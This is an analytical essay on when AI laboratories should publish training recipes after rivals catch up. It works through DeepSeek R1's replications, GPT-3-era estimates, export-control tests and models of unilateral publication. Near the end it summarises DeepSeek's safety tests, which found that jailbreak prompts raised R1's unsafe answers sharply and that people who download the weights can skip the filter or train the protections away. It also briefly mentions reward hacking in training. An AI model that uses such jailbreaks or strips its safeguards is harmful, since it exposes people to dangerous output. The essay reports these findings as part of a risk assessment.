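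That test isn't possible when a rival publishes nothing. A laboratory may then know only that the rival has a strong model, and should leave open how the rival trained it.

### What matching the result would cost

Checking whether a rival has matched a company's training costs requires knowing the number of chip-hours, the cost of the base model, and the number of failed runs before the one that worked. Companies rarely report all three. DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for R1 excludes the base model, which cost roughly $6 million according to Scientific American.

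Even the larger sum leaves out most of the cost of research. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion. If the reports were true, he argued, the company's total spending was not vastly different from an American laboratory's.

Training also gets cheaper for everyone, which can make an ordinary follower look unusually efficient. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling by a factor of about 4 each year. He also thought DeepSeek-V3, the model beneath R1, was weaker than American models developed a year earlier, which accounted for another factor of 2 in cost. On those assumptions, V3 should have cost one-eighth as much as those models (4 × 2 = 8), even without any special insight. His estimates deserve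 some caution because he ran a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. His reasoning still supports comparing the rival's cost with what the withholding laboratory would pay today.

The price of using a model is a poor measure of what it cost to train. AISI estimated that one long attack run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. Those prices depend on the model's size and the seller's profit margin, among other things, and are weak evidence of how efficiently the model was trained.

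### Amodei's "crossover point"

Amodei argued in the same essay that parity in reasoning models was temporary. Reinforcement learning on chains of thought was new, so every company was spending little on it, and raising the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore build good reasoning models if they started with a strong base model. He called this a "crossover point" and predicted it would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending rose to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

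Whether Amodei was right depends on what counts as a good reasoning model. Companies could still reach R1's level. He told ChinaTalk soon afterwards that several companies would make models of that quality very cheaply. By the end of 2025, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek had all released open models that Epoch AI scores above R1's May 2025 version.

Open models are still months behind the very best models. On Epoch AI's index, the lag grew from three months to four in 2026, which is not the rapid separation that Amodei's essay suggested. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that open models have become more competitive in practice. It claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's growth. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but the comparison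 counts against the view that early 2025 was a brief high point for followers.

The prediction looks too strong. More companies can build good reasoning models now than in January 2025, and the leaders' advantage is still a matter of months. It is less clear whether the followers have learned the leaders' methods for large-scale reinforcement learning or have relied partly on distillation.

This uncertainty matters for publication because a method may work differently at different scales. A rival that has spent $1 million on reinforcement learning has not necessarily learned how to keep a $100 million run stable or stop the model from exploiting errors in its rewards. Its success could justify publishing the basic algorithm, but it is little evidence that the rival knows what developers learn from the larger run.

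### Whether the knowledge is public

If a team with no inside contacts has rebuilt the capability from published documents, that is the most convincing sign that the recipe is public. Download counts, such as R1's 10.9 million by September 2025, measure only how widely the weights have spread.

The parts of a recipe can also be public well before anyone knows that they work together, so a laboratory cannot show public parity by finding each part in a different paper. GRPO had been public for eleven months when R1 came out, yet Sun told Scientific American that almost all the 2025 work on reinforcement learning in language models might have been inspired by R1. DeepSeekMath had given readers the algorithm, but not evidence that it could reach o1's level when combined with a strong base model and simple rewards.

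If the recipe isn't public, the laboratory should list who probably has it and how closely they guard it. The number of holders also affects how soon one of them is likely to publish.

### Two government tests

US export rules contain a formal version of this check. A company can argue that a control on its product serves no purpose because foreign buyers can get something comparable elsewhere. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) assesses such claims of "foreign availability". The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires evidence that the item is available in fact, comes from a non-US source, exists in sufficient quantity, and is of comparable quality.

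An item is "available in fact" to a country if the country produces it or can obtain it from a third country. BIS therefore has to ask who can get the item, and a laboratory should ask the same about a training recipe.

Comparable quality covers an item's technological approach as well as its function and performance. A comparable recipe would use a similar method to reach the same capability at a similar cost. A distilled model would not meet this test, however well it performed.

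Sufficient quantity means enough to make the control ineffective. A published recipe would easily meet this test because anyone can copy it, but a recipe known only to thirty researchers at two companies might not, because they can teach only the people they work with.

BIS also accepts many kinds of evidence. Its rules, as published online in the eCFR, list manufacturers' catalogues, maintenance manuals, trade articles, photographs and eyewitness statements. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 768* warns that one example is usually not enough to meet a criterion. The same caution would suit a laboratory whose only evidence of parity is a benchmark table.

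The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) considered whether to restrict university research, rather than goods, that might help the Soviet Union. It recommended leaving research open unless it met all four conditions. The technology had to be moving quickly from science to application, have direct military uses or involve production techniques, and offer the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term. The United States also had to be the only source of the information, unless the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

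This sole-source condition is particularly useful for training recipes because it accounts for how well other holders keep the secret. If two other American laboratories had known a recipe equivalent to o1's in late 2024 and guarded it as closely as OpenAI did, the case for secrecy would still have held under the panel's test. DeepSeek's paper would have removed that case for everything it explained, but not for the settings and data it left out.

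The export rules keep a control in place until evidence shows the item is available elsewhere, while the 1982 panel favored keeping research open unless there was a specific case for restriction. The panel had some evidence for its preference, since the National Academies report found no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a critical loss of technology. But that finding concerned the research community of the time, and a laboratory's unpublished training recipe is closer to an industrial process than to ordinary university science.

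## Estimating what publication still changes

Once a laboratory knows roughly who holds an equivalent recipe, it can estimate what its own publication would add. The calculation goes group by group. For each group of actors, the impact is the time by which publication advances their access, multiplied by what they do with that access:

impact = (T₁ × v₁) + (T₂ × v₂) + …

Here T is the number of months of access a group gains, and v is the effect of each month, positive if beneficial and negative if harmful.

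A rival that already uses the recipe gains no time from publication, so it adds nothing to the sum, however powerful it is. A fraud ring might gain years, but its v is close to zero if it has no chips to train on. Most of the impact comes from groups that could use the recipe but couldn't have found it themselves.

Estimating v takes a lot of guesswork, and using a single number is a simplification, since a month of access probably does more harm before defenders are ready than afterwards. T is easier to reason about because it depends on how each group would otherwise have got the recipe.

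### How a group could get the recipe anyway

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) uses the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where someone would acquire knowledge even without the publication in question. It describes three ways this could happen among people who might misuse AI research. An attacker with enough expertise and resources might discover the knowledge independently. Attackers might share it among themselves, so that one discovery serves many groups. Or another researcher might publish it.

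They warn against judging these routes by the most capable attacker. A state with a good research team may need no help, but many other groups have less talent and computing power. Quite a few groups could rebuild a model from a published description that very few outside the research community could have written.

The same questions apply to defenders, who are sometimes large technology companies. Shevlane and Dafoe think such companies are the most likely to discover a research insight independently. A late release may then give them nothing new while saving weaker attackers a good deal of time. This is one reason to doubt that publishing after parity is automatically harmless.

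Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. A software company can usually send out a fix for a flaw within weeks. No such fix exists for a criminal who imitates a chief executive's voice on the phone, because people rely on voices to recognize each other. But they deliberately leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and economic growth, and a full estimate would have to include these in v.

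### How long others would take to publish

The more organizations hold a recipe, the sooner one of them is likely to publish it. Suppose that N other organizations hold an equivalent recipe and that each publishes independently at a rate of 0.25 a year, a figure invented for illustration. A single holder would then take four years on average to publish. With N holders the rates add up, so the expected wait for the first publication is 4/N years. The table is based on this rate.

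| Other holders | Expected wait | Chance that nobody has published after a year | Expected wait, counting only the first two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 months | 78% | 19 months |
| 4 | 12 months | 37% | 10 months |
| 12 | 4 months | 5% | 4 months |

The last column accounts for the recipe going out of date. If better methods replace it after two years, a group that would have waited four years for it gains at most two years of useful access. This adjustment changes the estimate a lot when there is one other holder and hardly at all when there are twelve.

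The wait shrinks as more organizations learn the recipe, but it reaches zero only when equivalent content is already public. Even with twelve secret holders, the expected wait is four months, about as long as DeepSeek took to follow o1 with R1.

A group that might discover the recipe on its own can expect a shorter wait. If it would succeed at an average rate of once a year, and four other holders together would publish at the same rate, the combined rate is twice a year and the expected wait is six months.

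These waits can be used in the impact formula. If university groups could not find the recipe alone, and a hostile state's laboratory would take a year on average to do so, then with four other holders, publication would give the universities access 12 months sooner and the state 6 months sooner. If a month of university access does 2 units of good and a month of the state's access does 3 units of harm, the impact is (12 × 2) − (6 × 3), or +6.

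With twelve holders the universities gain 4 months and the state gains 3, so the impact is (4 × 2) − (3 × 3), or −1. The total is smaller in size and has gone from positive to negative. This is because the universities were relying entirely on someone else to publish, so the extra holders shortened their wait more than the state's. A release that would have been good a year ago may therefore be harmful now that more rivals have caught up, and a laboratory can't assume it has only become less important.

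### When laboratories copy one another

The table is based on the assumption that each laboratory decides independently. This is unlikely, because laboratories hire from one another, compete for the same customers and notice what the others publish.

If holders withhold a method because others do, the wait can be much longer than the average rate suggests. Suppose the industry is equally likely to be open, with each holder publishing at a rate of 0.45 a year, or closed, with a rate of 0.05. The average rate is still 0.25, but with four holders the expected wait is about 7 months if the industry is open and 60 months if it is closed. The average of those waits is about 33 months, compared with 12 if each holder published at the average rate. Four laboratories that adopted an embargo because the others had one would therefore give much less assurance of an early release than four that decided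 independently.

Imitation can also speed up publication. A researcher who sees a rival publish part of a method has less reason to keep quiet about the rest, and may want to claim credit before someone else does. If one partial release tripled the rate at which each remaining holder publishes, the expected wait for one of four holders to publish would be 4 months.

A laboratory's own decision can also affect these rates. If its silence helps keep other laboratories silent, publishing may lead them to publish too, and the estimate should include whatever their papers reveal. OpenAI began showing users a fuller chain of thought within weeks of R1's release, perhaps partly in response. Nobody can measure such effects precisely, so it makes sense to try several rates and see whether the decision changes.

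### What the public version leaves out

Recipes for the same capability are rarely identical, so publishing a withheld one still reveals whatever a competitor's published recipe left out. Suppose a start-up would need ten months of experiments to work out a complete recipe, and a competitor's paper covers the parts that would take seven of those months. Publishing the remaining parts would save the start-up at most three months, and less if another developer that knows them would soon have published them anyway.

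The amount of overlap is best measured in time saved, because a short passage can save more time than several pages of description. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* has several such passages. One gives the value of ε, which sets how far training can usefully shift the probability of an answer in one update, as 10 for the first reinforcement learning stage of R1. A reader who tried 0.2, the value in the earlier worked example of GRPO, would have set a limit fifty times tighter. According to the paper, a low value can cut off much of the training signal and worsen performance, while a high one can make training unstable.

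It also reports that R1-Zero's performance jumped about 8,200 steps into training, when the team raised the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. In R1's final stage, the team used rewards based on human preferences only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked reward hacking. Someone working from the original outline could have spent weeks on each of these details, but they were much less useful to groups that had already found workable settings.

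Publication can also reveal a better method than the public one. If a laboratory's method reaches the same score with a third of the computing power, publishing it would let outsiders use less computing power, even though the capability itself was already public.

### What confirmation is worth

Publication can also save time by showing which of several known ideas works. Suppose a team has five candidate methods, exactly one of which works, and has no reason to prefer any of them. If it tries them in turn, it is equally likely to succeed on any of the five attempts, so it should expect to need (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5)/5 = 3 trials. If someone confirms which method works, the team needs only one. At two months a trial, confirmation saves four months on average. A company with enough chips could test all five at once, so confirmation would mostly save it money.

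A list of failures has some of the same value. If a paper rules out two of the five methods, the expected number of trials falls from three to two. This is why DeepSeek's page or so on its abandoned experiments was useful to other teams. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which uses graphs to show how research projects developed, includes abandoned approaches and the reasons for dropping them in its account of R1. But a failure is weaker evidence than a success, because another team might have made the same method work.

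The months after o1's release were an example of this kind of uncertainty. *o1 a technical primer*, a forum essay from before R1, describes four ways OpenAI might have trained the model, following a talk by the computer scientist Sasha Rush. Two were process rewards and tree search. In a third, "guess and check", the model makes many attempts and trains on the ones that an automatic or learned checker accepts. In the fourth, "learning to correct", it trains on reasoning that contains a mistake followed by its correction.

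According to the essay, Rush thought the most likely answer involved process rewards. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap for reproducing o1, judged that OpenAI had more likely used tree search or similar sampling during training. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, had at first guessed process rewards combined with a shallow search. In *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, an Interconnects newsletter post from shortly before R1, he argued instead that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, though he expected language models to help by judging some of the intermediate reasoning. His team had seen a model begin to check its own work when they ran this kind of training for longer than usual.

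So a description fairly close to R1's recipe was already public before R1, but outsiders couldn't tell it was the right one. Some teams spent time on the alternatives. *O1 Replication Journey*, a progress report from October 2024, describes an attempt to build trees of reasoning steps, with a reward model to score each step and an algorithm to prune the branches. DeepSeek had tried and abandoned versions of both the trees and the step-scoring reward model.

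If all four candidates had been equally likely, a team trying them in turn would have needed 2.5 trials on average. R1 reduced this to about one by showing that rewards for correct final answers were enough. Mark Chen's statement then indicated that OpenAI had used a similar approach. In September 2025, after other laboratories had tried to replicate the work, Lewis Tunstall told Scientific American that the evidence for pure reinforcement learning was "fairly clear".

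OpenAI could therefore have confirmed little by publishing o1's recipe after January 2025. Outsiders still didn't know exactly what OpenAI had done, but a team that wants to build a reasoning model needs a method that works, and it doesn't much matter who developed it. OpenAI's knowledge of larger training runs, its unpublished settings and its failed experiments still had some value.

The 2.5 trials figure probably overstates how much R1 saved the best-informed teams. The primer argues that OpenAI had leaked enough to narrow the possibilities considerably, for example by indicating that o1 had learned to correct its mistakes without being programmed to. A team that had narrowed the candidates to two would have expected to need 1.5 trials, so confirmation would have saved it half a trial. But Lambert thought OpenAI's publicity had encouraged people to believe in search, and a team that believed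 in it might have tried the simple method last. Conjecture treats confirmation as a hazard in itself, which seems reasonable for a method that many people have guessed at but nobody has shown to work.

### Whether to count publication by others at all

Shevlane and Dafoe would leave the waiting-time calculation out of the decision. They accept that independent discovery and sharing between attackers reduce a paper's impact. But they think researchers should ignore the prospect that someone else will publish and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They would also exclude the argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature.

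Suppose five laboratories have the same dangerous training method. Each expects one of the other four to publish it within a year, so each concludes that its own paper would make the method public at most a year sooner. All five publish within a month. Their forecasts were correct, but only because the others had reasoned in the same way. If all five had followed a rule of withholding such methods, the method might have stayed secret for much longer.

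One reply is that people who are expected to publish could still decide not to, and a rule for the whole field might change their decision. No rule can undo the release of an equivalent paper that is already public.

This reply passes Shevlane and Dafoe's own test. If every laboratory followed the rule "publish only what is already public", the rule would never cause a secret to come out, because someone would first have to release it for another reason. If they all followed the rule "publish what someone will probably publish soon", their forecasts could cause the releases they predict. Researchers who cared about secrecy could therefore accept the first rule but would have good reason to reject the second.

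The reply works less well when the public version is incomplete. Ten papers might each add a tenth of a dangerous method, and each team could truthfully claim that its contribution was small. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging a paper together with the methods likely to develop from it. When OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019, some people objected that its text was too hard to direct to be useful for disinformation. By the time Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, later research had begun to remove that limitation. A laboratory that wants to release the missing settings for a public algorithm should likewise consider what researchers would do with them in the next few papers.

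Shevlane and Dafoe go too far in excluding every forecast, though. A laboratory can choose its own policy and may influence others in a similar position, but it can't choose for a company that intends to publish regardless. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 did not stop DeepSeek from publishing R1, and anyone who left DeepSeek out of a forecast would have badly overestimated how long the secret would last.

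A workable compromise is to count only the holders whose decisions wouldn't depend on the laboratory's own. If three of the four other holders would follow the same rule as the laboratory, only the fourth counts, and the expected wait is 48 months instead of 12. Secrecy then gains much more time. This method lets the estimate reflect Shevlane and Dafoe's concern without assuming that nobody else will act.

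### The least cautious holder

Each additional holder of a method makes an agreement to keep it secret more fragile, because any one of them can end the secrecy by publishing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can lead to too much publication even when everyone involved wants what is best for the world.

In their model, an action such as publishing has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each holder makes an estimate that equals V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose that V is −1, so publication would do harm, and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A holder publishes by mistake if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability p of about 16%. The probability P that at least one of N holders makes this mistake is

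P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

This is 16% for one holder, about 50% for four and 87% for twelve. It rises even if no holder is reckless or biased toward publishing, because the decision falls to whoever has the highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates is likely to be too high. Auctions have the same problem when the winning bidder is the one who most overestimated the item's worth.

The number of groups that know a method can also be larger than it looks. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know its mechanism. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced it together and published it. A laboratory that counts only its rivals could similarly miss a university group able to assemble a training recipe from scattered papers.

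A holder can allow for the curse by requiring a larger expected benefit before it publishes. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this threshold for holders who cannot communicate, assuming that the true values of possible actions are spread around zero as widely as the errors in the holders' estimates. With two holders, each should act only if its estimate is more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

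When more rivals have the method, secrecy is likely to end sooner, which lowers the stakes of publishing. But a holder's enthusiasm for publishing also becomes less trustworthy, because if several others have chosen not to publish, the one that wants to may well have misjudged the risk. A laboratory that publishes because a leak seems inevitable may reveal a method that would otherwise have stayed secret.

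Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which holders make themselves less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They could share their reasoning or vote. If talking would reveal too much, a holder could imagine the vote and publish only if it thinks most of the others would agree. This resembles Shevlane and Dafoe's question about the whole field, but here the laboratory has to consider what the other holders believe as well as what it would like them to do.

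The principle discourages people from acting alone even when they are right. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that past experience does not clearly support it. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, so the curse happened to bring them closer to the right amount of independent action.

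Something similar may be true of AI laboratories, whose commercial interest in secrecy works against the curse and could easily keep a harmless and useful recipe unpublished for years. They also read much of the same research on risks, so their errors are probably similar, and twelve laboratories may behave more like three or four independent ones. For most recipes, the curse is therefore a fairly weak reason to withhold. It deserves more weight when a mistake would be serious and at least one laboratory with the recipe has a commercial reason to give its methods away, for example because it sells computing services and wants more people to train models.

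## Who can use a late recipe

Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "Goldilocks zone" for the range of capability in which publication matters most because groups can apply the knowledge but are unlikely to discover it themselves. A leading laboratory is usually above this zone, and a petty fraudster with a laptop is below it.

### Where different groups fall

A rough way to locate the zone is to multiply the chance that a group could apply a recipe by the chance that the group would otherwise lack it. The table shows the results for a recipe as new to outsiders as R1's was in January 2025. The percentages are invented, so only the pattern matters.

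| Group | Could apply it | Would otherwise lack it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratories | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Well-funded followers | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Academic groups | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Low-skill misusers | 2% | 100% | 2% |

Who falls in the zone depends on the kind of knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe describe two extremes. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, even very capable groups gain from reading about it. A ready-made program that exploits a software flaw takes so little skill to run that the zone includes amateurs.

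One AI release can contain several kinds of knowledge, each with its own zone. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a strong scientific insight is most useful to highly capable groups that fell just short of finding it. Code is more useful to less capable groups, since capable ones could write it themselves after reading the paper. Weights help people who can't afford the training. In the table's terms, releasing weights might raise the misusers' chance of application from 2% to 60% without teaching them anything about training.

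Delay also changes which groups a release helps. The strongest groups stop needing the recipe first, because each month gives them another chance to work out the method or hire someone who knows it. Meanwhile, weaker groups can become able to use it as chips get cheaper and other people release base models and training software. A late release therefore tends to help weaker groups than an early one would have. This can be good or bad, depending on whether those groups are mostly universities or mostly criminals. Either way, a laboratory can't judge a late release by its effect on the rivals it was originally worried about.

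### Estimates from the GPT-3 era

OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in 2020, including many of its settings, but did not release the weights or training code. In 2022 one researcher studied nine language models similar to GPT-3 and estimated how much various disclosures had saved, or would have saved, later groups. The estimates are the researcher's judgements, informed by project records and conversations with developers. Each has a range that the researcher thought 90% likely to contain the true value.

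| Disclosure | Who would benefit | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training code | EleutherAI | 2 months sooner | 1 to 6 months |
| GPT-3's training code | Meta | 2 weeks sooner | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Large data sets and the code to prepare them | EleutherAI | 4 weeks sooner | 1 to 10 weeks |
| GPT-3's settings | EleutherAI | 2 weeks sooner | 0 to 6 weeks |
| GPT-3's settings | Anyone replicating GPT-3 | 8% less computation | 1% to 20% |

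EleutherAI is a research collective that began with volunteers. Its members worked on their training code from December 2020 until they released a model called GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, and a working copy of GPT-3's code would have saved them much of that time. Most of them worked far less than full time, so the estimated saving is longer than it would be for a full-time team. Meta's log of its own GPT-3 replication covers only about 11 weeks, and the company had more engineers with more experience, so the same code would have saved it less time.

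To estimate how much a replication would save by having GPT-3's settings, the researcher combined two guesses about the share of a project's computation spent finding good settings. The researcher's initial guess was 35%, and someone who had trained large models at a company guessed about 10%. Giving the second guess three times the weight of the first produces (3 × 10% + 35%)/4, or about 16%. The researcher then halved this, because a team without GPT-3's settings could have borrowed those of a similar model. The estimated saving for a replication costing about $6 million was roughly $440,000, with a range of $68,000 to $1.6 million.

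The researcher was also 90% confident that publishing training code a year or more after the model would speed up the leading developers by no more than a month, because they already had their own equivalent code. An exception would be code containing a big efficiency improvement that those developers didn't know about.

None of these savings helps with access to enough computing power, which the researcher considered the largest obstacle. The practical skill to keep a very large training run working came second, and the ability to come up with the ideas mattered less. If that ranking is right, a paper that explains an idea removes one of the smaller obstacles.

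A group that seems too poor to use a recipe may need only one grant to do so, because a sponsor can suddenly cover the largest cost, computing. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, let EleutherAI use its chips for free because it wanted to test them. French research agencies provided €3 million worth of computing for an open model called BLOOM.

### What followers built after R1

A newer test comes from the open projects that tried to replicate R1 in the first months after its release. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys these projects, whose teams had to supply the training data and settings that DeepSeek had left out. The table shows five of the projects, with scores on the 2024 AIME, the mathematics exam on which R1 scored 79.8%.

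| Project | Developer | Starting model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-R1 | Hugging Face | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Imitation of R1's solutions | 36.7% |
| DeepScaleR | Agentica Project | R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning on 40,000 problems | 43.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | StepFun | Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning on 129,000 problems | 48.1% |
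| DAPO | ByteDance | Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning on 17,000 problems | 50.0% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Xiaomi | Xiaomi's own 7-billion-parameter base | Reinforcement learning on 130,000 problems | 56.4% |

Followers came from several of the groups in the earlier table. They included ByteDance and Xiaomi, which are very large companies, and the University of Tübingen and the University of Illinois, which contributed data sets for reinforcement learning. There were also small demonstrations, such as TinyZero, which applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen model with only 3 billion parameters.

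DeepSeek had not released its training problems, so other teams put much of their work into preparing their own. An automatic check is only useful if the stored answer is right and a program can recognize a correct reply. DeepScaleR removed problems that a model always solved, and those it never solved, because the unsolved ones often had faulty answers. ByteDance's team rewrote its problems so that every answer was a whole number, which a program can check without deciding whether two formulas are equivalent. Open-Reasoner-Zero removed multiple-choice questions and proofs.

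A check can also be too strict. The small team that built Bespoke-Stratos, a set of about 17,000 worked solutions, found that its rule-based check kept only 25% of R1's attempts. When the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judge the answers to mathematics questions instead, it could keep 73%. The team could never have trained GPT-4o-mini itself, but it could pay to use it.

The projects also used one another's work. About 72,000 of Open-Reasoner-Zero's 129,000 problems came mainly from Open-R1's data. Light-R1, another replication, used DeepScaleR's model to screen a million mathematics problems for difficulty and kept about 76,000. Once a few groups had filled some of the gaps in DeepSeek's paper, the next group had much less to do. An outsider can therefore do more with a partial recipe than its own skill would allow, because it can wait for a stronger outsider to publish the missing parts.

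All this was much faster than the response to GPT-3, when outsiders waited about two years for downloadable models of the same class. The main reason is probably that R1's followers didn't have to train a language model from scratch. Most of them started with a free Qwen model that Alibaba had already trained. They therefore avoided most of the computing cost that had held back GPT-3's followers, and needed fewer people who knew how to manage an enormous training run.

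The two cases aren't fully comparable, though. The groups that trained small models did not reproduce the 671-billion-parameter R1, just as EleutherAI's model was much smaller than GPT-3. It seems that R1's recipe quickly became usable at small scale, which is enough for research and some products but not for competing with the best models.

The 2022 estimate for settings may also be too low for this kind of training. Saving 8% of R1's reported $294,000 would be worth about $24,000. But by 2022 developers had years of experience choosing settings for ordinary language-model training, whereas in early 2025 few outsiders had any experience with reinforcement learning on long chains of thought. Without guidance, outsiders would have wasted more runs.

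### Separating the recipe from the weights

DeepSeek released R1's weights along with the paper, so anyone could distill R1 as well as follow the recipe. The followers' success therefore doesn't show what the recipe achieved alone. Eight of the outside data sets that Zhang and colleagues describe for supervised training contain reasoning generated by R1. The teams that used only those data sets benefited from DeepSeek's reinforcement learning without running any themselves.

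DeepSeek's own comparison separates the two effects for one model size. The table adds the survey's later results for Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters.

| Training | 2024 AIME |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from the base model, by DeepSeek | 47.0% |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model, five other projects | 48.1% to 60.4% |
| Imitation of 1,000 R1 solutions (s1K-1.1) | 56.7% |
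| Imitation of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples | 72.6% |
| The 72.6% model, followed by reinforcement learning (Skywork-OR1) | 79.7% |

For a group with a 32-billion-parameter model and no access to R1's outputs, the recipe was good for about 50%, or 60% with later improvements. Access to R1's outputs was worth considerably more. It was also cheaper. DeepSeek's direct run lasted more than 10,000 steps with 512 attempts in each, so the model had to write over 5 million attempts, one token at a time. To distill R1, a developer trains on finished examples, which a model can process much faster than it can write them. (This leaves out the cost of training R1 and having it write the examples, which DeepSeek had already paid.)

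A follower may need only a small data set. The s1K-1.1 data set has 1,000 examples, chosen for difficulty, variety and answer quality from 59,000 questions that R1 had answered. LIMO, a similar project with 817 examples, reached 57.1%. Both projects started from a version of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, whereas DeepSeek started from the plain base model, so the data sets may have contributed a little less than the scores suggest. Choosing the examples also took work, since LIMO began with tens of millions of problems. But a group could repeat the training itself without any knowledge of GRPO.

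The recipe helped even groups that already had R1's outputs. Skywork's model gained about 7 points from reinforcement learning and matched R1 on this exam, despite being about a twentieth of its size. DeepScaleR improved DeepSeek's smallest distilled model from 28.9% to 43.1%. These groups benefited most from having both the weights and the recipe, and would have taken longer to get the same results with the weights alone.

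Companies that could train their own base model seem to have gained most from the recipe alone. When Xiaomi used it to train MiMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, without R1's solutions, the model reached 56.4%, about the same as DeepSeek's distilled model of that size (55.5%). Two projects that applied reinforcement learning to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached only 36.7% and 43.3%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the base model, because the projects also differed in their algorithms and data, and one of the two Qwen projects used only 8,000 problems. Still, it suggests that the same published method can help a company like Xiaomi much more than a group that has to rely on a free base model.

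The projects reported these scores themselves, and the exam has only 30 problems, so a gap of two or three points means little. Some training sets may also contain test questions. Light-R1's team found that several open data sets overlapped with MATH500, another common test. On the newer 2025 AIME, Skywork's model scored 69.0% and Open-Reasoner-Zero 36.0%, about 11 and 12 points lower than on the 2024 exam. The advantage of combining distillation with reinforcement learning still holds on the newer exam, but the claim to have matched R1 looks weaker.

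### What a reader still has to supply

*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that the key to training a reasoning model is hard questions, a reliable way to check answers, and enough computing power. The paper provides none of these, so readers have to get them elsewhere.

Most readers lack the computing power to use the recipe at full scale, even if they know every setting. Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 chip-hours on H800s. A university group with eight H800s would need about 12,600 hours, or 17 months, to supply that much computing, and the model wouldn't fit in the chips' memory. Its 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes even at one byte each, and the eight chips have 640 gigabytes in total.

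Building a reliable check is less expensive but takes skill. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming contest sites, which don't publish the tests they use for marking, so it had one of its earlier models write programs to generate tests. The team threw out any test that a known correct solution failed, and chose tests that caught known wrong solutions. Without the second step, a faulty program might pass and training would reward the fault. A good university group could follow this description, but a group without experienced programmers would struggle to tell whether its tests were any good, and might find out only after wasting the training run.

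The paper also gives a sense of how much engineering a large run takes. DeepSeek's system has four parts: one generates attempts, one runs the neural networks that help score them, one applies the rule-based checks, and one updates the model. Running thousands of programs against their tests is slow, so the system does this while other parts are working. When a phase ends, the system moves models off the chips to free memory for the next. The paper credits six of its 18 core contributors with building this system and keeping large-scale training stable. Someone who has read the GRPO formula would still have to hire people with those skills.

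A small experiment needs far less than a model like R1. Someone training a 3-billion-parameter model can use public software, a public data set and a few rented chips. Academic groups that could not build anything close to R1 can therefore still test why the method works or apply it to a narrow problem.

The 2022 ranking of obstacles therefore needs a qualification. Computing power and expertise still limit who can build a leading model, but open base models have greatly reduced how much of either a group needs to make some use of a new training method. A laboratory worried about weaker actors should ask what they could do with the recipe and the best base model they can download. If it instead asks whether they could repeat its own project, it will underestimate the risk they pose.

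### Misusers and the recipe

Most people who want to misuse a reasoning model have little reason to train one. *DeepSeek-R1* warns of two risks from the model's release, and both start with the weights. Users can jailbreak the model by wording requests to get around its refusals, and its improved reasoning can make the resulting dangerous plans more practical. People can also train a public model further until its protections fail.

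DeepSeek's safety tests suggest how much a misuser could get this way. The team combined unsafe questions with 2,232 jailbreak prompts and had a version of GPT-4o judge the answers. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the original questions and to 85.9% after jailbreaking. The jailbreak figure fell to 4.3% when DeepSeek added the filtering system it uses in its own service, but someone who downloads the weights doesn't have to install the filter. OpenAI's o1, which users could reach only through OpenAI's service, gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of the jailbreak questions. These are DeepSeek's own tests, and an answer marked "unsafe" isn't necessarily useful to a criminal. But they show that someone running R1 privately faced very little resistance, and having the recipe would not have reduced it further.

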